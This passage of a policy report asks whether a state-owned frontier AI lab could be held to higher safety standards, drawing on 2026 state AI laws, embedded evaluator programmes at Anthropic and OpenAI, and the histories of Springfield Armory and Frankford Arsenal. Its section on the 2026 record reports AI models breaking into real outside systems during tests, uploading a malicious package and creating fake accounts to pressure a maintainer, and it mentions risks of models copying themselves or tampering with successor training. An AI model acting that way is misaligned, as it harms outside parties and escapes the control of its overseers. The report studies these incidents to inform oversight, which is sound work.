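# Could a state-owned frontier AI lab be built and held to higher safety standards?

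## State ownership of an AI lab and the meaning of a higher safety standard

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026, the leading labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are private companies. A state-owned frontier lab would do the same work, but a government would own its assets. Governments have owned dangerous technical operations before. The United States made rifles in Army arsenals, and it still owns the laboratories that design its nuclear weapons.

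The feasibility of a state-owned frontier AI lab depends on whether a government could hire the people, buy the computing power and keep up with private rivals. Whether public ownership would make the work less dangerous to everyone else is a separate question, since a government could afford a lab but run it carelessly, or enforce strict standards but fall years behind. Judging the lab's safety also requires defining "higher standards", which can mean several things, and comparing them with the rules private labs already work under.

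### What a frontier lab does and where it can harm outsiders

A frontier lab develops a model in four stages. In pre-training, the lab runs a very large body of text and other data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips, and a program adjusts the network's internal numbers until the network predicts the data well. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Further training turns this predictor into a usable assistant or agent. Staff supply examples of good answers, and in reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks while the program strengthens behaviour that scores well. Next, testers measure what the model can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computers. Finally, the lab releases the model by letting customers use it over the internet or by publishing the weights.

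Few organisations work at this scale. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a blueprint for federal law. It would cover only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

Harm can start well before release exposes a model to people who may misuse it. A thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. Staff also use new models inside the company, often for months before release, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) places some of the most severe risks in this internal use. A model with aims its developers did not intend might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. A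 model being tested for hacking skill can also attack real targets if the test environment is connected to the internet.

This last danger materialized in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Apollo Research, testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. This matters particularly for a state lab, because a government might well keep its models secret and not sell them. That would remove the risk of misuse by customers, but the risks of theft, internal use and testing would remain.

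### Forms of state involvement

A government can control part of a lab's work without owning any of the lab, or own the lab and leave others to run it. The table lists five forms of government involvement, from lightest to heaviest.

| Form | Who owns the assets | Who employs the staff | Who sets the safety rules | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority shareholding | The company; the state holds some of its shares | The company | The company, within general law | The company's managers and board; the state only if it has bargained for a veto |
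| Soft nationalization | The company | The company | The company, subject to government contracts and orders | The company, and the government as far as its contracts and orders reach |
| Federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) | The operator or the sponsoring agency, depending on the center | The operator | The operator, under its agreement with the agency | The operator, or the agency by withdrawing work or money |
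| Government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) | The government | The contractor | Usually the owning agency, through the contract | The agency, or the contractor's managers on site |
| Government-owned, government-operated (GOGO) | The government | The government | Usually the owning agency | The agency's own chain of command |

Minority shareholding, the form of state ownership in the equity-stake plans of 2026, changes the least. The state votes its shares and collects any dividends, while managers still decide what to train. Soft nationalization can give the state much more control without transferring ownership. A government might use contracts, access rules and security orders to require security clearances for key staff, restrict who may buy a model, or hold back a release.

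A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a privately run body that works for one US agency under a long-term agreement. It is exempt from the civil service pay scale, which is much of its appeal. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap that applies to most government workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. The paper proposes an FFRDC to evaluate AI models and estimates that setting one up would take roughly 12 to 18 months from first public notice to full operation. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, an existing FFRDC, the California Institute of Technology manages the laboratory and NASA sets the strategic goals. For example, NASA decided to send another rover to Mars and gave the laboratory the job of building and operating it.

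The Federation of American Scientists also cites an expert panel's view that the best sponsors set only "the what" and leave "the how" to the laboratory. That advice is sensible for research but fits safety less well, because many important safety decisions, such as whether to connect a test machine to the internet, are about how the work is done.

A lab can be both a GOCO and an FFRDC, since "GOCO" describes property and "FFRDC" describes an agreement. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, is both. The government owns the site, and a management and operating contractor, which may be a university or a company, employs the staff. A GOGO establishment has no contractor. Public employees work on public property under the agency's orders, as they did in the Army arsenals. Nationalization, which some writers now urge for AI, would bring a private lab into state ownership, but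 the government would still have to decide whether to run it directly or hire an operator.

None of the five forms includes an outside enforcer. Under self-regulation, the body that owns or runs an activity also sets and enforces its safety rules. Under external regulation, the enforcer is not responsible for the activity's output. A legislature can impose external regulation on private companies and public laboratories, or exempt either. But ownership changes the incentives. A government that owns a lab is responsible for meeting its deadlines, while one that only regulates the lab has little to lose if it misses them. An agency that hires a contractor to run its site can fine or replace the contractor, but an agency that runs the site itself would have to punish itself.

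### Four tests of a higher standard

A state lab meets a higher safety standard than private labs if it passes four tests:

1. Its written rules are stricter than theirs.
2. Somebody outside the lab's chain of command enforces those rules.
3. Its record of outcomes is better, with fewer or less serious accidents, thefts and unauthorised actions for a comparable amount of dangerous work.
4. It has proved that it can stop work when stopping is costly.

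A state-owned lab can have stricter written rules than its private rivals and still do worse on enforcement, outcomes and stopping, as an invented example shows. A ministry founds a lab and gives it stricter written rules than any company has. Models under test may not connect to the internet, and two senior scientists must sign before training resumes after a warning. The head of safety reports to the lab's director, who reports to a minister who has promised parliament a model by June. In the first year, models escape the test environment four times, compared with once at a private rival that runs similar tests. In May there is a serious warning, and the minister's office waives the two signatures because the June deadline is close.

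Written rules are the easiest of the four to compare, since anyone can read two documents side by side. Outcomes are harder to compare. A lab that trains weak models will have few accidents even if its safety practice is poor, and a lab that works in secret may have accidents that nobody hears about. Shared measurements are also lacking. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make evaluation results difficult to compare. A promise to stop is weak evidence, so the evidence has to be an occasion when the lab did stop, at a loss to itself.

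### The written rules for private labs

The basic document at a private lab is its safety framework, in which the company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework. Three states have given such documents legal force: California through SB 53, New York through the RAISE Act, and Illinois through the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US market for AI (Dougherty, 2026).

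Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws. DLA Piper (2026) explains that all three require large developers to publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that violates its own framework therefore violates the law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists incident reporting among the laws' shared features.

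Only Illinois adds an outside audit, on terms set out in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to check their compliance annually. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement on 1 January 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are small for companies of this size, since even at the revenue threshold the maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

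The larger weakness is how much the laws leave to the companies. ARI points out that the statutes do not guarantee that a framework is adequate, and that developers can revise their own safety commitments at will. It distinguishes checking whether a developer follows its framework from checking whether the framework is good enough. The Illinois audit covers only the first, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year. OpenAI itself has asked for more than state law. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a federal framework that would build on what the company describes as an emerging consensus among the states.

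A state-owned lab could easily exceed this part of the baseline on paper by adopting a framework with fixed minimum standards that its managers could not rewrite. But it could also fall below the baseline. US constitutional doctrine generally bars states from regulating the federal government without Congress's consent, so a federal lab would probably be exempt from all three state statutes. Even without that exemption, a lab that sold nothing would not reach the Illinois revenue threshold. Unless Congress wrote equivalent duties into the lab's founding law, public ownership would remove legal obligations that private labs now have.

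### Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies have let outsiders test their models for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early model versions, which have supplemented the company's own tests since GPT-4. In the autumn of 2026, two companies went further and brought assessors into their offices.

Anthropic moved first when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would get employee-like access. The company tied the step partly to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes reported that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR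 publishes its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but the company can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls inside them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes examples from the company that include customer data, privileged legal material and details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

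The first assessment under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In a lighter exercise earlier that year, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The difference may be partly due to the subject, since competitors want to know how fast a company's research is moving. Whatever the reason, the public can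 read METR's conclusions in the October assessment but cannot check most of the evidence for them.

OpenAI followed on 16 November by giving more organisations narrower access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this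 looked a lot like contract work.

The terms Mowshowitz quotes limit what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

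Critics compared this with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without prior approval. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

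Anthropic likens METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected that comparison in September, before the company had announced its detailed terms. Part of the objection is about independence, since METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The stronger part is that Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it, whereas a bank examiner acts for a regulator whose powers come from statute. The publishing terms of October do not resolve this. The assessors are outside the company's chain of command and can embarrass it, but they cannot order it to do anything. A state lab would be subject to stronger outside enforcement if a law gave an independent body the right to inspect the lab and halt its work.

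### The private record in 2026

The safety record that a state lab would have to improve on is poor. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. According to Сизов, a new case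 of AI agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two from late August.

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British state, had a similar accident in July when it ran Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reported no resulting harm. One case cannot show how often such mistakes happen, but it shows that public employees can make the same kind of mistake as private ones when setting up a test.

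The record also includes how the companies treat internal critics, though here the facts are disputed. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over the handling of sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides. The three reject the company's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Whichever account is right, OpenAI investigated and decided the matter alone. Five weeks later it let in outside assessors under rules that limit which employees may speak to them freely.

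There are few examples of private labs stopping work over safety. The clearest dates from the same day as the dismissals, when Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The company called the impact of those actions minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). The suspension presumably slowed some of its testing, but it did not halt training or sales. Government has imposed the costlier stops. ARI writes that the Trump administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." The administration does this without owning any of the labs concerned.

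## Springfield Armory: how a government factory lost its technical lead

Springfield Armory in Massachusetts was the longest American trial of the government-owned, government-operated form. Congress authorised it in 1794, and public employees made muskets and rifles there for the Army until the 1960s. *Conservative Innovators and Military Small Arms* (Raber, Malone et al., 1989), a history written for the National Park Service, describes it as probably the longest continuously operated industrial plant in the United States by the time it closed in 1968. It is relevant to a state-owned AI lab because it once led its field but then had to compete with private designers, and the Army bureau it belonged to also tested its competitors' work.

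### From muskets to the M1

The armory had finished its first 295 muskets by the end of 1795, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Arsenal Act* (2011). Over the following decades the Ordnance Department, the Army bureau responsible for weapons, pushed its factories to make muskets with interchangeable parts, which required precise gauges and new machines. Thomas Blanchard's copying lathe, patented in 1819, cut irregular wooden shapes such as gunstocks at scale, and Springfield soon adopted it. Blanchard then licensed the design to private makers of axe handles, shoe forms and wagon-wheel spokes, according to War on the Rocks. Arsenal craftsmen also helped the country's young gauge and machine-tool firms. Raber and colleagues warn that historians have often overstated the armory's influence, because its methods suited gun-making better than most other trades.

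Government ownership both helped and hurt the armory. The armory had no insurance or sales costs, and steady public money let it keep skilled workers through slumps. But it could not secure its own funding, and it often had little say over what it made.

The armory's greatest success, the M1 rifle, came slowly. In 1901 the armory began work on a semi-automatic rifle, which reloads itself after each shot. The inventor John Garand arrived in 1919, the Army accepted his M1 design in 1936, and preparing for full production took another four and a half years. At the time, the M1 was the most advanced standard infantry rifle in the world. During the Second World War the armory delivered more than 3.1 million of them, over six times as many as Winchester, the only other maker.

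Orders for the M1 began to fall in early 1944, and the Army did not plan to keep the factory busy in peacetime. The Army now needed more kinds of weapons than its arsenals could make, and private firms had shown that they could supply them. Those firms had also profited from war work all over the country, which made it politically difficult for the government to compete with them. By 1947 the armory's managers had secured a different role for it in research, design, pilot production and technical oversight of contractors. Its reputation then depended heavily on its next rifle.

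### The M14 against the AR-15

The Army wanted a light rifle that fired full-power .30-calibre ammunition and could also fire automatically. This was close to impossible, because a powerful cartridge makes a light rifle very hard to hold steady in automatic fire. Springfield's candidate, the T44, competed against a Belgian design, the FN. The National Park Service's *Post WWII Rifle Development* records that after tests in the summer of 1953 the Army nearly dropped the T44, and allowed it only a last trial in Alaska. Springfield's technicians fine-tuned their rifles for the cold, and the FN ran into unexpectedly severe problems. The Army adopted the T44 as the M14 in May 1957.

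By then research had undermined the case for a powerful rifle. The Operations Research Office, a civilian group that Johns Hopkins University ran for the Army, found that infantry usually fought at ranges under 300 metres, where bursts of fire worked better than single aimed shots. This favoured a small, fast bullet that produced little recoil. Eugene Stoner, a designer at an aircraft company's ArmaLite division, built a rifle that fired such a bullet, the AR-15, in less than nine months.

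Continental Army Command, which directed the Army's land forces in the United States, set the requirements for Stoner's rifle. Kern (2006), in *The Influence of Organizational Culture on the Acquisition of the M16 Rifle*, traces how the required range grew. The Infantry Board, which tested equipment for its users, accepted 300 yards but expected the command to reject that figure, so it asked for 400. The command reportedly believed that Pentagon leaders thought in terms of 1,000 metres, and it raised the requirement to 500 metres. At that distance the bullet had to pierce both sides of a steel helmet. Neither increase was based on combat evidence, but Stoner redesigned his cartridge to comply.

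Several organisations then tested or reviewed the rifle, with conflicting results.

| Date | Who judged | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Infantry Board | The AR-15, with minor changes, should replace the M1 |
| 1958 | Ordnance, at Aberdeen Proving Ground | Water in the bore could make the barrel burst |
| 1958 | Army experimentation centre at Fort Ord | Light, high-velocity rifles had more overall combat potential than the M14 |
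| 1958 | Powell Board, an Army review | The concept was good but the .223-calibre round was not; the Army should develop a .258-calibre version |
| September 1962 | Comptroller of the Defense Department | The AR-15 was up to five times as effective as the M14 |
| January 1963 | The Army's development and materiel commands | Only the M14 was acceptable for general use |

In February 1959, the Army's chief of staff, General Maxwell Taylor, ordered the service to buy only the M14. His reasons were as much diplomatic as technical, because the AR-15 did not fire the cartridge that NATO had adopted a few years earlier at American insistence. ArmaLite's parent company sold the AR-15's manufacturing rights to Colt for $325,000 and a share of royalties. *Adapting to Flexible Response, 1960-1968* (Poole 2013), the Defense Department's official history, reports that Colt asked the Army for a new test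 in June 1960, but Ordnance's chief of small-arms research refused. Colt then turned to the Air Force, which wanted a new rifle for its base guards. In 1962 a Defense Department research agency sent 1,000 AR-15s to South Vietnamese soldiers, and the combat reports were enthusiastic.

The September 1962 comparison came from the office of Charles Hitch, the department's comptroller. The office also rated the AR-15 as more reliable, more durable and easier to maintain, and it rated the M14 somewhat below the old M1 and far below the Soviet AK-47. Hitch's office had no rifle of its own to defend, but its study group included Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hallock, an Army officer who had come back from Vietnam determined to replace the M14. The study was therefore not neutral, and its figure of "up to five times" is better read as one side's best case than as a measurement.

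Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, responded by ordering the Army to make its own comparison. The small-arms experts who ran the technical tests had come from Ordnance and favoured the M14. They judged the AR-15 by traditional criteria that it was almost certain to fail. Ordnance officials also looked for the most accurate .30-calibre ammunition and sent a plane to Louisiana for it. After rumours spread, the secretary of the Army asked the service's inspector general to investigate, and the inspector general documented a substantial bias toward the M14.

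Ordnance had some reason to doubt the AR-15. A barrel burst at Aberdeen, and the rifle, renamed the M16, later malfunctioned in Vietnam. But the bureau did not judge its rival fairly, and the bias came to light only because outside officials had the authority to investigate. A department that owned a frontier AI lab while testing private companies' models would have a similar conflict of interest. It could choose tests that suited its own models, or hold rivals to standards it had never applied to itself. Under the four tests, the Ordnance case is a failure of outside enforcement that stricter written rules would not have prevented.

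### Four explanations for the closure

McNamara stopped orders for the M14 in early 1963 and announced the same year that Springfield would close. After a year of review, he confirmed the decision in November 1964, and the Army had closed the factory by 1968.

Slow innovation is the most obvious explanation. The M14 took more than a decade to develop and was still close to an improved M1. Armory engineers preferred designs that existing machinery could make, partly because the Ordnance Department would not pay for major improvements to the plant. Poole names the M16's adoption as a factor in the closure. But the Army was partly to blame for the delay, since it had asked for incompatible features and had preferred the M14 to the AR-15 in 1959. Slow design also does not explain why the Army gave up Springfield's work on production methods and quality control, which was still good.

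McNamara called the M14's manufacturing record disgraceful in July 1961, but much of the trouble arose outside Springfield. Ordnance's weapons command gave the armory six months to prepare manufacturing data that normally took twelve. Harrington & Richardson, a private contractor, used the wrong steel for some parts, and several rifles broke apart during test firing. When the Army retested the rifles made by Harrington & Richardson and Winchester, it found 1,784 defective. Springfield made only 167,100 of the 1.38 million M14s, but Raber and colleagues conclude that it outperformed every private maker except TRW, a missile and space company that had designed a new plant for the job.

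Cost was the official reason, and it is the weakest of the four. Analysis by the armory's supporters discredited the savings that McNamara claimed. They had an interest in the result, but the Army's figures were also unreliable. When Springfield replaced faulty M1 parts for contractors, the Army charged the expense to the armory's overhead, which made private production look cheaper than it was. Limits on the number of M14s the armory could make also raised its overhead. Raber and colleagues, drawing on the historian Edward Ezell, call the Army's closure studies "rigged" because the two main ones assumed from the start that the armory would close. Once the savings came into doubt, supporters of closure argued that private industry had made the armory unnecessary.

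Private companies did lobby. Colt hired a firm to promote the AR-15, and its campaign somewhat exaggerated the M14's faults. McNamara's investigation of M14 production began with a speech by Senator Margaret Chase Smith, who feared layoffs at a subcontractor in her state, Maine. But in October 1961 the Army refused Harrington & Richardson a contract, citing poor performance, even though Congress and the White House had both pressed the company's case. Rock Island Arsenal in Illinois, also a government establishment and home of the Army's weapons command, recommended closing Springfield and proposed to take over its work. Colt's lobbying helps explain which rifle the Army bought, but it explains much less about why the Army moved the armory's functions to another public establishment.

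The fourth explanation concerns who controlled the money. *What led to the decline of the Army's arsenal system?* (Lofgren, Acquisition Talk, 2021) draws on the historian Thomas Lassman, who traces the decline to the gradual centralisation of decisions under the secretary of defense. Ordnance was one of seven Army bureaus, known as the technical services, whose chiefs used to justify their budgets directly to Congress. A 1949 law introduced a "performance budget" that put the Army staff between the bureaus and their funds. McNamara's Planning-Programming-Budgeting System then organised spending around multi-year military programmes, so money was assigned to a weapon rather than to the institution working on it. In 1962 he also abolished most of the bureau chiefs' positions and moved their work into a new Army Materiel Command. Lofgren argues that this system left the arsenals without a clear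 place, because central staffs planned the weapons and contractors made them.

This account explains better than the others why Springfield had so few powerful defenders, but it doesn't explain why the Army was already turning to private suppliers in 1944, five years before the first budget reform. Nor does it explain why the arsenals at Watervliet, Rock Island and Picatinny, which were governed by the same system, were still open in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service. The explanations fit together best as a sequence. The shift to private suppliers took away most of Springfield's production, and reorganisations in the mid-1950s took away its control of purchasing. The reforms of 1962 then removed the bureau that had protected it, just as the trouble with the M14 made Springfield the easiest arsenal to close.

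A state AI lab could be vulnerable in the same way. Frontier training needs large sums every year, and if the lab's budget passed through a department with other priorities, the lab could fall behind without anyone deciding to close it.

### The Arsenal Act

Springfield closed even though a federal law, the Arsenal Act, favoured public production. A provision from 1920 required the Army to have its supplies made in government factories as far as they could do so "on an economical basis". But an older provision, from 1853, allowed the secretary of war to abolish any arsenal, including Springfield, that he considered useless or unnecessary.

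Older descriptions of the act, including the Congressional Research Service's, place it in section 4532 of Title 10 of the federal code and include the power of abolition. Congress deleted that power in December 2014 and later renumbered the section, effective February 2019. The duty to use government factories when economical remains in force as section 7532 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. PolicyRisk's *Factories and Arsenals*, based on an April 2026 release of the code, gives the same wording.

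The surviving duty is weak because the act defines neither "supplies" nor "economical basis" and leaves the Army to make the comparison. Under Army policy from 2004, officials were to rely on private industry as far as practical, and private companies made most of the Army's equipment. Congress has since considered firmer protection for some public facilities. A 2026 bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would stop the Army from cutting a depot's workload by more than 10% unless it told Congress how it planned to shift other work there. A law founding a state AI lab would need terms of that kind, because a general preference for public work would leave the lab dependent on whoever calculated the costs.

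### A public producer as a check on private ones

The argument for keeping arsenals predates the act. In the 1850s Jefferson Davis, then secretary of war, and his chief of ordnance resisted moves to hand all arms-making to private firms. They argued that government factories kept improving the Army's weapons and let the Ordnance Department check the quality and prices of contractors' work. An agency that makes rifles knows what they should cost, can tell whether a contractor's difficulty is real, and can help solve it.

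In the M14 programme, for example, Springfield knew how to heat-treat the steel to the required hardness, but the Army's purchasing office in Boston believed the fixed-price contracts forbade sharing this knowledge with manufacturers. Brigadier General Elmer Gibson, whom the Army had put in charge of the programme, gave contractors access to the government's technical information. According to Poole, they were producing ahead of plan within six months.

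William Crozier, the chief of ordnance from 1901 to 1918, accepted that arsenals might be cheaper than contractors but warned that relying on them would make it harder to expand production in an emergency. He was proved right in the First World War, when two private firms made nearly 2.2 million rifles, about seven times the wartime output of the government's two rifle plants.

A public AI lab could provide a similar check. If it trained large models itself, it would know how much time and computing power a safety test takes, so the government could judge whether a company was telling the truth when it called a proposed test impractical. The lab would also have its own evidence when a company redacts what outside assessors have seen, as Anthropic did with METR's October report. But this works only for technology the public lab has mastered. Springfield had no established practice to measure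 a contractor against for weapons it had never made. A lab several years behind the frontier would be in the same position with the newest models.

The Army lost this check when Springfield closed. Rock Island could not replace the armory's technical support for contractors or its supervision of their research. That left the Army without an effective way to develop its own small arms or to control the quality of those it bought. Raber and colleagues, who made this judgement, clearly admired the armory, but they also criticise its conservatism and its reluctance to adapt to commercial methods. In 1989 they found that the Army still lacked informed oversight of small-arms development, and that the dispersal of the armory's staff and facilities had so far proved irreversible.

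## Frankford Arsenal: ammunition testing, the M16 failures and closure

Frankford Arsenal in Philadelphia did for ammunition much of what Springfield did for rifles. The Army opened it in 1816, and by the 1960s it reported to the Munitions Command. It developed ammunition and advised the Army on whether contractors' ammunition was good enough to buy. The U.S. Army's *Ammunition Development Program* (1968) describes both jobs in the M16 programme. Frankford developed the specification for the rifle's tracer cartridge, whose bullet leaves a visible trail. Remington, a private company, had developed the standard cartridge, so for that one Frankford tested primers, cases and powders made by others.

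Frankford's advice went to the Munitions Command and to the project manager for rifles, an Army officer who had run the M16 programme since March 1963. Unlike the Ordnance experts who had favoured Springfield's M14, Frankford had no powder of its own to defend. Its case therefore shows how much influence a public laboratory's technical advice has when others make the decision.

### How the Army changed the powder

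The M16 uses gas from each fired cartridge to reload. Some of the gas behind the bullet passes through a small port in the barrel and drives the bolt carrier backwards, which pulls out the empty case. A spring then pushes the carrier forward to load the next round. A change of powder can therefore change the timing of this cycle. Timing is usually measured by the cyclic rate, the number of rounds a minute the rifle fires in continuous automatic fire. The M16's specification set an upper limit of 850 rounds a minute.

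Remington's cartridge used IMR 4475, a DuPont powder made of tiny extruded tubes. The specification required a bullet speed of 3,250 feet per second, give or take 40, at an average chamber pressure of no more than 52,000 pounds per square inch. Remington said these figures were correct when it sold the Army 600,000 rounds in mid-1963. But when the Army wanted 150 million rounds, DuPont said its powder could not reliably meet both requirements. The project manager thought the makers had picked the best lots of powder for the small order, which would be impractical for a large one.

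The Army could lower the speed, allow more pressure or find another powder. A joint committee of the armed services had unanimously refused a lower speed in June 1963. In January 1964 the Army raised the pressure limit to 53,000 for the first million rounds, but the Air Force did not agree. The day after the Army's decision, Olin Mathieson offered WC 846, a "ball" powder with roughly spherical grains, and guaranteed that it would meet the specification without waivers.

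The search for alternative powders had started late. In July 1962 Frankford had noted that powder companies lacked the test equipment, weapons and cartridge parts they needed for development work. The Army signed contracts to provide these items only between December 1963 and April 1964. In September 1963 Frankford discussed other powders with the project manager, who agreed that special cartridges would probably need a different powder but considered other tasks more urgent.

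By March 1964 the Army was testing candidate powders from DuPont, Olin and Hercules, while cartridge makers pressed for a decision. Olin, which also loaded cartridges, warned that it would miss its production schedule if the Army chose DuPont's powder, because DuPont needed eight weeks to supply it. Olin could start at once with its own powder, WC 846. Remington and Federal, the other cartridge makers, could also keep to schedule if the Army approved WC 846 by 30 March. The Army later moved that date to 30 April.

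The Army ran the firing tests from 17 March to 10 April, and nobody measured the cyclic rate. The U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968) calls this omission the most notable example of incomplete testing in the programme. After the tests, the Munitions Command judged both WC 846 and a new DuPont powder, CR 8136, suitable. That spring Colt asked to deliver rifles that fired up to 900 rounds a minute. The joint committee agreed without test evidence, so the Army relaxed the limit on cyclic rate just as it approved a powder that made the rifle fire faster.

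Frankford measured the effect about a year and a half later, in firings completed by January 1966. It fired 12,000 rounds through each of six rifles and found that WC 846 produced a higher cyclic rate and more malfunctions than a DuPont powder. The project manager had already written in December 1965 that one of the approved powders was directly related to an increase in malfunctions. That same month the Army agreed to arm its combat battalions in Vietnam with the M16.

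The remedy was a heavier buffer. The buffer sits behind the bolt carrier, absorbs its recoil and slows the mechanism. Colt formally proposed the change in March 1966, and the first rifles with the new buffer left the factory in December. By then soldiers had been using the faster powder in rifles with the old buffer for much of the Vietnam build-up.

### Jams in Vietnam and the Ichord inquiry

Complaints from Vietnam mounted in late 1966. The worst malfunction was a failure to extract, in which the empty case stayed in the chamber and the soldier often struggled to clear it. An Army technical team that arrived in October found dirty chambers, worn parts, too much oil and a shortage of cleaning equipment. Many officers and sergeants knew little about the rifle. The project manager had relayed the need for a chamber brush in June 1963, but the Army did not award a contract for one until May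 1966.

In May 1967 the House Armed Services Committee appointed a special subcommittee under Representative Richard Ichord. The subcommittee visited Vietnam in June. According to two colonels on the trip, at least half the men interviewed had experienced serious malfunctions, mostly failures to extract, and about half preferred the M14.

In its October report, the subcommittee condemned the Army's management and wrote that the failure to correct the ammunition's deficiencies "borders on criminal negligence". It named ball powder as the major contributor to the malfunctions and found that test data had not justified the change. It also suggested that Olin's close relationship with the Army and its long-held position as sole supplier of ball powder might have influenced officials.

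The Army's chief of staff responded by ordering an internal review. The panel compiled more than 3,500 documents, surveyed troops in Vietnam and answered each of the subcommittee's findings. It was not independent, since its members worked for the Army, but it conceded that commanders at various levels had neglected to supervise the care of the rifle. It also found that just two of roughly 250 tests had taken place in the tropics, the only region where the rifle had seen combat.

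The U.S. Army panel accepted that ball powder had increased the total number of malfunctions, but not that it had caused the most dangerous ones, failures to extract the spent case. Those failures had fallen sharply in tests after the Army adopted ball powder, presumably because the mechanism had more energy to pull out the case. The panel blamed them on poor cleaning, worn extractors and corroded chambers. A Marine Corps inspection found about 65% of its rifles unserviceable because of pitted chambers. Chrome-plated chambers, which resist corrosion, entered service from September 1967 and appeared to reduce extraction failures.

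The panel was less convincing on the decision. It formally disagreed with the finding that tests had not justified the new powder, but it had found no document showing adequate testing. It seems to have objected to the finding's wording. The panel found no evidence of improper influence involving Olin and noted that the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, was still investigating.

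### How much of the blame belongs to Frankford

Later writers have defended Frankford's engineers by arguing that they lacked data and time. The record of 1962 to 1964 supports this, since the equipment contracts came late and the manufacturers' schedules set the deadline.

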